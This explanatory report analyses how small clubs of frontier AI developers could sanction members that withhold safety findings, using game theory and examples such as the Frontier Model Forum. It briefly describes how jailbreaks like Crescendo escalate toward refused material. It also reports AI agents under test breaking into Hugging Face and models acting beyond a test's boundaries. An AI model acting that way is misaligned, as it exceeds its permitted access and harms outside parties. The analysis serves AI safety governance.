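# Sanctions and credible expulsion in small safety information clubs

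## What is a safety information club, and what rules do the existing ones have?

A safety information club is a small group of organisations that share safety findings and can withhold them from outsiders. In artificial intelligence (AI), the likely members are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Their findings concern ways to misuse or attack those models, and dangerous capabilities discovered in them. The companies compete for the same customers, and each would gain from seeing the others' findings but has reasons to keep its own private.

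The closest existing example of a safety information club is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose six members are all large AI developers. In March 2025, they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum has published nothing on what it would do about a member that receives information but never shares any. Any club of this kind has to work out whether it can penalise such a member, and whether a threat to expel a developer would be credible if that developer supplies much of the information the others want.

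### One jailbreak, several developers

Suppose a developer's security team finds a new jailbreak. Anthropic's post on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards. In one example, a technique called Crescendo that Microsoft described in 2024, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves by small steps towards material that the model would normally refuse to produce (Business Standard, *AI jailbreak*, 2026). Microsoft said that fewer than ten exchanges could be enough. Jailbreaks exploit the tension between training a model to follow instructions and training it to refuse some of them. Every developer faces that tension, so a technique that defeats one company's model may well defeat another's. The team tries its jailbreak on the rival models, and it works on all of them.

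Once the team has fixed its own model, it could stop there. It could publish the technique, but attackers would learn it as soon as rivals did. It could write to each rival separately, but the channels are poor. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Adam Gleave, who leads the testing non-profit FAR.AI, and his co-authors, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for jailbreak reports. It adds that even when developers listen, they contest how severe a finding is and don't guarantee that they will act on it. Or the team could send the technique to a club whose members have agreed in advance who receives such information and what they may do with it.

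Sending the report would be a contribution, meaning safety information that a member gives the club at some disadvantage to itself. Rivals learn from the report that the sender's model had the weakness. Engineers have to write it up and answer questions. The sender also gives up the weeks in which only its model would have been safe. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that companies will rationally limit what they share if taking part in a sharing forum could trigger a duty to report to a regulator. The sender also benefits from sharing, since a disaster at one developer could lead regulators to act against all of them, but most of the benefit goes to its competitors.

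Free-riding means taking the club's information while withholding one's own. A developer that kept the jailbreak to itself would still receive every technique the other members sent, and would fix its model against those too. It would be better off than a member that shared, at least until the others noticed or began withholding information themselves. If every member withheld its information, none would receive any.

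A sanction is the club's penalty for such conduct. It might be a private warning, suspension (the temporary loss of some or all membership benefits), or expulsion (the permanent loss of membership by the club's decision). Graduated sanctions start small and increase with repetition or seriousness.

A sanction deters only if the member expects the club to impose it. A threat is credible if those who made it would still want to carry it out when the time came. Suppose the developer withholding the jailbreak also has the best security team in the industry and has supplied half of what the club knows. Its rivals want it to believe that they expel free-riders, but if they expelled it after catching it, they would lose all its future findings. They may prefer to complain and carry on, and a developer that foresees this has little reason to fear expulsion. In the extreme case, it is an indispensable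 member, meaning that the club would not be worth running for the others without its contributions.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). According to the legal publication Lawfare, every major frontier developer except xAI is a member, though this count leaves out Chinese developers.

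In September 2024, the Forum's *Membership* page listed three conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a safety record, which includes public guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks, internal reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and support for outside research. It must also show "clear intentions to contribute", which means taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and helping to fund its safety work for at least three years. None of these conditions requires a member to share its findings.

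The sharing itself rests on the separate agreement that the Forum made public in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, after about a year in which the members' experts and lawyers worked out its scope and legal protections. It covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (tampering with the material on which a model trains)
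- threats, such as the identity of a group that is trying to break into or manipulate a model, or its methods of attack
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in developing biological weapons, in cyberattacks or in acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses: threat detection, safe model development, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring systems, and vulnerability assessments of a company's own systems. A member that received the jailbreak could train its model to resist it or add it to a set of tests, but could not use it for purposes outside safety and security. These limits give the sender less reason to fear what a rival will do with the report, but they don't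 require members to share anything.

The Forum says the arrangement is working. In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, it announced that members had shared material including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had drawn on the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. It also planned to try sharing with frontier developers that are not members. In May it added that the first year had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms.

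These claims are hard to assess. The Forum's overview page, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists only three updates: the March 2025 announcement, the February report and the May brief. None of them gives the number of items shared or a breakdown by member, so an outsider cannot tell whether all six members contribute or two contribute and four only read. The most specific exchange the Forum has described took place before the agreement and concerned work that members were publishing anyway, so they gave up little by telling their rivals. In that exchange, the Forum arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's threat reports.

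The text of the agreement is not public. The Forum has not published any duty to contribute, any way to check whether members withhold findings, or any penalty for withholding them. It describes the sharing as voluntary, so a member that shared nothing would break no published rule. The Forum also does not appear to publish bylaws, where a non-profit would normally set out how it suspends or removes a member. Such rules may well exist in private or in tax filings. In its May brief, the Forum advises anyone designing a sharing body to establish governance structures that "sustain participation over time", but it does not describe its own.

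Late in 2026 the Forum released the first version of a tool that a system of penalties would need, a scale for grading jailbreaks that get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards, with public comment open until 21 December. Business Standard lists its four factors: what new capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad or powerful that capability is, how easily someone can use the technique, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic's earlier draft of such a scale proposed five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If that is roughly right, a member could report many minor jailbreaks and still withhold most of what matters. The Forum's scale is meant to help developers decide what to fix first, but a club could also use it to tell serious omissions from minor ones.

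### Newer bodies and their powers

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that it was planned to launch at the end of the year or in early 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. By 4 December 2026, there was no confirmed sign that it had launched.

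The companies' model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can investigate, fine and expel its members. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that most brokers can hardly do business without belonging, so expulsion may amount to exclusion from the industry. Lawfare traces the strength of such bodies to mandatory membership, industry funding and a government agency that can direct or veto what they do. Their rules bind members with the force of law. Stan reports that the three AI companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without federal backing, the Standards Authority could copy FINRA's rules but would still lack its main penalty, because a developer it expelled could go on selling its models.

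The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, is still a draft. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies, published it for comment in August 2026, and its drafters included staff of Nvidia, Cisco, Red Hat, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike. Companies would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, under a system modelled on NASA's for aviation, and the exchange would notify those affected and turn the lessons into guidance. The Linux Foundation, which runs the alliance, describes a design for shared learning "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement" in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The alliance is also far from a small club, since it lists more than 100 companies, though not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). When a questioner doubted that members would share with rivals,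 Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, conceded that some company would always ask whether sharing was best for it.

The White House accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, has firmer dates. The Associated Press described it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to discuss how to carry it out, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce by then a process for internal controls, partly to ensure that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent committee of its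 board review its compliance by the same date. The White House named no penalty for missing a date. None of these milestones requires a company to share its findings with another, though four of the six signatories also belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

The Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration that governments and companies signed in November 2026, comes a little closer to being a safety information club. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, promised to provide early warnings when something goes wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promise, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

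### How developers scored on an earlier promise to share

Sixteen companies had already made a similar promise in voluntary commitments to the White House, signed between July 2023 and July 2024. One commitment was to share information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, four of them about information sharing, and gave a company a point wherever its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

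| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
| Shares information with governments | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |

All 16 companies earned the point for joining a group, because each had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. There was much less evidence that they shared anything with each other. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing with governments, through agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models for risk assessments.

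The Forum's six members had the six highest scores across all 30 indicators, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The gap is weak evidence that membership makes a company share information. Membership itself earned most of the points for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, though this accounts for only about 3 of the gap's 34 percentage points. The companies that joined may already have taken safety more seriously. The scores also measure disclosure, so a company that warned its rivals in confidence and told nobody else would have received a zero. The evidence stops three months before the Forum's agreement, so it cannot show whether the agreement changed anything. Wang and colleagues did find that the White House had set up no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept their word.

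A club could not easily turn to the courts either. Governments can require a developer to report certain incidents to an authority, but that is different from requiring it to send a jailbreak to a competitor. Antitrust law seems to let rivals exchange technical information about threats, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, but it does not require them to. If the Forum's agreement is a contract, a court might enforce its limits on how members use information, but it could hardly enforce sharing that they have only volunteered. The members therefore have to give one another a reason to contribute. But each of the Forum's members has only five others to learn from, so expelling one would deprive every remaining member of a fifth of its sources, and of more than a fifth of its information if the expelled member had been finding the most.

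## When is the prospect of future exchange enough to keep a few rivals sharing?

Developers that nobody can force to share safety findings may still share them if withholding now means they lose access to the others' findings later. Game theorists study this as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice each period and can respond to what the others did earlier. For a simple club, the theory gives an exact figure for how much members must care about the future to keep sharing.

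### Five equal members

This example uses illustrative numbers for a club of five equally strong developers. In each period, every member either contributes its findings or withholds them. A member that contributes loses 3, in engineers' time and lost advantage, and gives each of the other four members something worth 2. If everyone contributes, each member receives 4 × 2 = 8, loses 3 and nets 5. A free-rider keeps the full 8, and an outsider gets 0.

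If the members meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma with several players. A member that withholds saves 3 and loses nothing, whatever the other four do, because its contribution would have benefited only the others. All five face the same choice, so nobody contributes and each gets 0, although each would have had 5 if all had contributed.

Now let the exchange continue with no fixed end. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a member puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 5 next period is worth 4.5 today. Suppose also that the club always catches a free-rider at the end of the period and expels it for good. Each member then has two options:

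- contribute in every period, which is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ)
- withhold, which is worth 8 now and 0 ever after.

Contributing is at least as good as withholding when 5/(1 − δ) ≥ 8, which means δ ≥ 3/8. At δ = 0.9, contributing is worth 50, far more than the 8 from withholding. At δ = 0.3, it is worth about 7.1, so a member does better to take the 8 and leave.

The general condition is

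δ ≥ c / ((n − 1)v)

where n is the number of members, c is what it costs a member to contribute for one period, and v is what one member's contribution is worth to each of the others. The product (n − 1)v is therefore everything a member receives in a period when all the others contribute. Sharing is easier to sustain when contributing is cheap compared with what the others send. If a contribution cost 1.5 instead of 3, members would need a δ of only 3/16. If it cost more than 8, no amount of patience would be enough. The condition assumes that the club never misses a free-rider, and a club that sometimes does needs more patient members.

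### Sharing is one equilibrium among many

The example is a simple case of the folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it. In an equilibrium, no player would gain by changing only its own plan. Roughly, the theorem is that if the players are patient enough and the game has no known end, almost any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. In the example, the other four can hold a member down to 0 by sending it nothing.

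The theorem shows that lasting cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. Universal withholding is also an equilibrium, however patient the members are, because a member that contributed alone would lose 3 and receive nothing. Unequal arrangements can also last. Suppose four members contribute and let the fifth read for free. Each of the four receives 6 from the other three and loses 3 by contributing, for a net gain of 3, while the fifth receives 8. If the four would stop sharing as soon as one of them withheld, each prefers to continue when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 6, or δ ≥ 1/2. A club could then keep a free-rider indefinitely, because no member would have a reason to change its conduct.

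The equilibrium a club reaches depends on what its members expect each other to do. A published duty to contribute, which the Frontier Model Forum lacks, would help settle those expectations.

### Ending all exchange or excluding the offender

A club could also respond to a breach by ending all exchange. The offender would get 0 in every later period, just as it would under expulsion, so the condition remains δ ≥ 3/8. The innocent members would much prefer expulsion, because each would fall from 5 a period to 3 if the remaining four kept sharing, but to 0 if all exchange stopped.

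Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, worked out when a group would carry out such an exclusion. In each round of their game, members first vote on whom to exclude, and a single vote is enough to exclude someone. The remaining members then choose whether to cooperate. Exclusion lasts one round, after which the offender may return.

Members follow a strategy called Banishment, in which they cooperate and vote against anyone who defected, voted to exclude a member without cause, or failed to vote against an offender. Without that last rule, members might let the offender stay, because they would all be better off with its future contributions. In a parable that opens the paper, a hunter who skipped the hunt argues that everyone in his tribe will have more meat if they keep him, and the tribe expels him at once. Under Banishment, the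 whole group shares the benefit of sparing an offender, but each member that spares it is penalized individually. The rule does not stop the members from all agreeing to forgive an offender.

In the five-member example, a member that withholds saves 3 but loses 5 in the next period if it is excluded for one round. One round of exclusion therefore deters withholding when 5δ ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 3/5. Permanent expulsion also deters members who are less patient, because it takes away more.

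The threat of exclusion can sustain cooperation even when everyone knows which round will be the last. Normally, everyone would defect in the last round because there are no future exchanges to protect. Members would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. But Hirshleifer and Rasmusen point out that if everyone will defect in the last round anyway, the group loses nothing by expelling someone just before it. This makes the threat credible, which keeps members cooperating in the earlier rounds.

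This solution works only if an outsider does worse than a member of a group in which everyone defects. A safety information club that offers only information does not meet that requirement, because a member that receives nothing is no better off than an outsider. Both get 0 in the example. A free-rider expelled just before the last round would therefore lose nothing, and sharing would still unravel.

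Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also say that their model does not fit firms that compete in the same market. Such firms would usually gain from removing a rival, so the difficulty would be preventing them from expelling one that had done nothing wrong. A safety club is a mixed case. An expelled developer keeps selling its models and the other members lose its findings, but some of them might be glad to see a competitor deal with jailbreaks alone.

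### What monitoring allows

The analysis so far has assumed that everyone knows who withheld. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, dropped that assumption for companies that share reports of security breaches. Their simplest case has the same form as the five-member example. Each company that shares gives every other company a gain G and bears a cost L. With N companies, all of them do better when everyone shares than when everyone withholds if G > L/(N − 1). The example meets this condition, since G is 2 and L/(N − 1) is 3/4.

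The companies are alike, and their spending on security doesn't depend on what they learn from each other. Each either discloses fully or conceals something. The drawbacks of disclosure include paperwork, lost reputation and giving up the chance to gain customers when a competitor is attacked. Nobody observes concealment directly, but an assessment detects it with probability above one half and wrongly flags an honest company with probability below one half.

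In one version, an independent monitor, such as a government body or a research group, publishes its assessment of every company. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that a version of the folk theorem then applies, so sufficiently patient companies can come close to full disclosure. Members must be able to tell from the assessments which company is concealing information, or they would not know whom to penalise. In a two-company illustration, when the monitor flags one company, that company's expected future payoff falls and the other's rises. This keeps the average payoff high, which ending all exchange would not do. Penalties can be smaller when the monitor is more accurate. Both companies in the illustration are disclosing everything, so every flag is a mistake, and members must be prepared to penalise a company that has probably done nothing wrong.

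The other version has no monitor. Each company judges the others from what it can see of their security, and none knows what the rest have concluded, so every company announces its judgements after each period. The others use a company's announcement to decide how to treat third parties, never how to treat the company that made it, so it has nothing to gain by lying. This works only with more than two companies, because somebody other than the suspect and its accuser has to be able to judge.

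Competing developers may find that arrangement hard to copy, since a developer could win customers by getting a rival suspended. The victim of a breach may also have reasons not to report it. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, studied communities in which members pass on news of misconduct so that everyone can shun the offender. A victim may prefer to shirk in turn rather than report the offence. If exclusion is permanent, that temptation is so strong that the community can sustain no more cooperation than two partners could on their own. The community can sustain more if it eventually forgives offenders.

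Naghizadeh and Liu do not say how patient companies must be or how that depends on the accuracy of monitoring. They also assume that monitoring is free. Their result shows that a club can succeed with imperfect evidence, but a particular club cannot use it to judge whether its own evidence is good enough.

### What a small membership changes

Free-riding is easier to detect in a small club. In a club of five equal companies, each member has only four others to watch. One free-rider deprives every other member of a quarter of what it would have received, so the others have good reason to look into a shortfall. In an alliance of 101 equal companies, the loss would be 1%, which the others might never notice.

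However, the condition for sharing is easier to meet in larger clubs, because each member has more to lose. In the table, the cost is still 3 and the value is still 2, and only the number of members changes.

| Members | Net payoff per period if all contribute | Lowest δ that sustains sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | −1 | none |

A large club can replace a member it expels, but a safety club may have nobody to admit because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose all five members of a club have a δ of 0.45, which is enough to sustain sharing among five but not among four. If they expelled a free-rider, the remaining four would have no reason to keep contributing. All exchange would end, and each innocent member would lose 5 a period, rather than the 2 they would lose if the four kept sharing.

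The table probably overstates the value of each additional member. Naghizadeh and Liu also consider a case in which members' findings overlap, so each new contributor adds less than the one before. If several developers would have found the same jailbreak, the club loses less by expelling one of them.

### When a developer expects to win the race

The discount factor, δ, reflects how much a member values later payoffs and how likely it thinks the exchange is to continue. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a game that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. For a player who cared equally about every round, δ would be 0.8 once the five rounds were over.

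Ordinary impatience would do little to weaken a safety club. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing AI developers, Gan (2026) assumes that developers discount the future by 0.25% a month, which leaves the discount factor δ at about 0.97 over a year. The prospect of winning the race could reduce δ much further.

Suppose a developer thinks it has a 5% chance each month of gaining a lead so large that it no longer needs the others' findings. It would then see a 54% chance of still needing them after one year and a 29% chance after two. A free-rider keeps receiving findings until the club catches and expels it, so δ should be measured over that delay. In the five-member example, this developer would keep sharing if the club could catch and expel a free-rider within about 19 months. If the developer put the monthly chance at 10%, the club would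 have to do so within about nine months.

A lead expected by a particular date is more damaging to sharing. In Gan's illustrative calibration, which uses a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Suppose one of them expects to have no use for a safety club after that, and the club needs six months to catch and expel a free-rider. The developer can then withhold its findings for the last six months, because expulsion would come too late to matter to it. If the others foresee this, they have less reason to send it anything in the months before, which gives it less reason to share with them.

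Several developers might each expect to win, and each would then have a low δ, even though most of them must be wrong. A single confident leader could also undermine sharing. If the other four knew it would stop contributing, they would be like a four-member club and would need a δ of at least 1/2 to keep sharing.

### Would a shared accident restrain the leader?

One reply is that even a leader should want its rivals to be safe, since a catastrophe at any of them could ruin it too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes this argument about AI races in general, and adds that nobody knows in advance who will win and that even a decisive lead may be temporary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also doubts that the winner would clearly gain a decisive advantage. If developers believed that leads are uncertain and short-lived, their δ would rise, because they might need the club again.

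A shared risk of accident makes contributing more attractive but expulsion less of a threat. Suppose half the value of each contribution, 1 of the 2, comes from a lower risk of an accident that would hurt every developer. The sender then gains 1 from its own contribution, and so does any developer outside the club. A contributor nets 8 + 1 − 3 = 6, while a free-rider still nets 8. But an expelled developer now gets 4 a period if the other four keep sharing, because their work makes it safer too. Expulsion therefore deters only if δ is at least 1/2, up from 3/8. A threat to end all exchange would need a δ of only 1/4, because the offender would also lose the shared safety, but so would everyone else. Fear of an accident would make penalties unnecessary only if a developer's own gain in safety from contributing exceeded the 3 it gives up to contribute.

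Whether the gain is that large depends on how dangerous the leader thinks the race is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analysed two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the technology gets ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β, and safety advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. Between the two cut-offs, the firms may race or keep a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

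The reply therefore holds only if the leader believes the danger is great. Even when a safe pace is an equilibrium, a leader already far ahead of safety may keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Greater patience favours a safe pace, so a developer with a low δ has less reason to slow down as well as less reason to share its findings.

In Gan's model, too, developers race even though they all have a stake in avoiding catastrophe. Each counts only part of the danger its own speed adds but gets the full benefit of better odds of winning. The calibration assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race, compared with 4.1% if a common rule set their pace. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of that gap, or 44% if the assumed chance of catastrophe from racing is 25%. The scenario varies speed and holds safety effort fixed, so it shows how a prize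 can outweigh a shared danger but not how much information developers would share.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, 338 participants chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe option that risked a serious setback for themselves if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk of that setback from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how often they chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These two patterns come from exploratory analysis done after the planned hypotheses had failed, so they need confirmation, but they suggest that a trailing developer, as well as a confident leader, might put speed ahead of safety.

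A shared danger also restrains rivals only if they can see what the others are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses another model to show that if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, even when each would stop if the other did. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a case where a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its model. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the wait until deployment is short enough, because a longer wait lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

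## How can a club tell that a member is holding back?

When a member reports nothing for six months, the other members can't tell from its record whether it is hiding findings or has none. The member may also be unaware of an event it ought to report. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the breach. If so, OpenAI could honestly have told a club before the disclosure that it knew of no such attack.

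### What a club can count and what it must infer

A club can count reports, record attendance and time replies to follow-up questions, but it has to infer how much a member found and kept to itself. Even lateness is hard to measure, because the club knows when a report arrived but only the member knows when it made the discovery.

Counting reports also rewards the wrong conduct, since a free-rider can attend every meeting and send in a minor jailbreak each month. Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, advised in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that sharing channels focus on "signal rather than volume". That spares recipients trivial reports, and members do have to be selective. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving their agents.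 But selectivity also gives a quiet member an excuse, because it could leave out a serious incident and claim to have misjudged it.

Repeated silence is still evidence that a member is holding back. Suppose an honest member has a 50% chance of finding something worth reporting in any quarter, and the others initially see a 10% chance that a given member withholds everything. They should raise that estimate to 18% after one silent quarter and to 64% after four in a row. A free-rider can avoid suspicion by sending something small every few months.

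The club could also ask each member to sign a quarterly statement that it has reported every serious finding. If a withheld finding later came out, the club could point to a false statement, which is easier to judge than silence. But a member that has not looked for problems can sign honestly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has acknowledged that disclosure rules may encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, according to a summary by PulseAugur. A club that penalises withholding would therefore also need to ask how thoroughly each member tests its models.

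### How likely must detection be?

In the five-member example, the club has so far caught every free-rider. Now suppose that it catches a member that withholds with probability q in each period, never accuses an honest member, and still expels for good. Withholding saves the member 3 today. If the club finds out, the member loses 5 in every period from the next one on, which is worth 5δ/(1 − δ) today. Contributing is at least as good as withholding when

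q × 5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means q ≥ 3(1 − δ)/(5δ).

At δ = 0.9, the member stands to lose 45, so a detection probability q of about 7% is enough to make it share. At that q, a free-rider would last about 15 periods on average before the club caught it. At δ = 0.5, the member stands to lose only 5, and the club needs a q of 60%. Patient members will share even under poor monitoring. A developer that expects to win the race soon has a low δ, so the club has to watch it much more closely.

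Slow detection makes the condition harder to meet. If expulsion comes one period later than in the example, the free-rider collects another 8 before it leaves. At δ = 0.9, this raises the threshold only to about 8%. At δ = 0.5, even a 100% chance of detection doesn't deter free-riding, because the free-rider gets 8 + 4 = 12, while contributing forever is worth 10.

A club can combine several weak detection methods. If two independent methods each have a 4% chance of exposing a free-rider, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%. This passes the threshold at δ = 0.9, although neither method would alone.

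### Penalties based on a noisy signal

A club may notice that it is receiving less information without knowing why. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a similar problem among firms that agree to limit output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand is weak.

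The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then limit output again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but still go through with the price wars, because if they ignored low prices, each would have a reason to overproduce.

A club could use the total flow of useful findings in the same way. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that the flow falls below the club's trigger with probability 10% when all five members contribute, and 40% when one withholds. Each time it does, all exchange stops for T periods. The value V of belonging to the club is then given by

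V = 5 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 0.9^T × V).

A member that withholds once saves 3 but raises the chance of a stoppage by 30 percentage points. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.9^T) × V, where T is the length of the stoppage in periods and V is the value of membership. This loss is 2.9 for a three-period stoppage, slightly too little to deter withholding, and 3.5 for a four-period stoppage, which is enough. With four-period stoppages, membership is worth about 38 instead of 50, even though nobody ever withholds. The club could avoid most of that loss if it could tell which member was responsible, as the monitor in Naghizadeh and Liu's model can.

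### Secretariats, rivals and outside testers

An independent secretariat could receive reports in confidence, log who sent what and tell the members about shortfalls. Its main costs are staff and secure systems. The long-lasting fisheries and irrigation systems that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied also had monitors who answered to the members. But a secretariat sees only what members send, so it can detect withholding only through gaps and oddities in the reports and in how members' models behave. If four members report variants of a jailbreak and the fifth, with a large security team, never does, the secretariat has reason to ask why. It could also question a member whose model already resisted a technique when the club first heard of it, though good general safeguards might explain the resistance.

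Members can look for unreported weaknesses by testing one another's models. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in August 2025 that they had tested each other's public models (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*). According to Fladgate, by September 2026 they were negotiating a legally binding agreement to do so again, and each would promise not to retain the other's data. Such tests can expose a weakness without showing that the model's owner knew about it. They would also miss models that a company uses only internally.

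Outside testers sometimes see more. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its testing partners had identified incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. But testers depend on the company for access and for permission to speak. The UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. The auditors required by the White House accord may learn more than testers do, but the accord does not oblige them to tell other developers.

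### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company and can see some of its internal records. Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

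These are the best terms Anthropic offers. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms:

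- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, although it had asked to analyse internal incidents as well.
- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
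- Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment evaluations and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Checking a promise to contribute to a club would presumably be outside their remit too.

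The reported terms at both companies cover what evaluators may publish, but do not mention what they may tell a club privately. Rivals could read METR's published findings on incidents at Anthropic, but perhaps long after a warning would have been useful. A club could ask each member to let its evaluators tell the secretariat only whether they had seen a serious finding that the company had not reported. The secretariat could then question the company without the evaluators having to reveal the finding.

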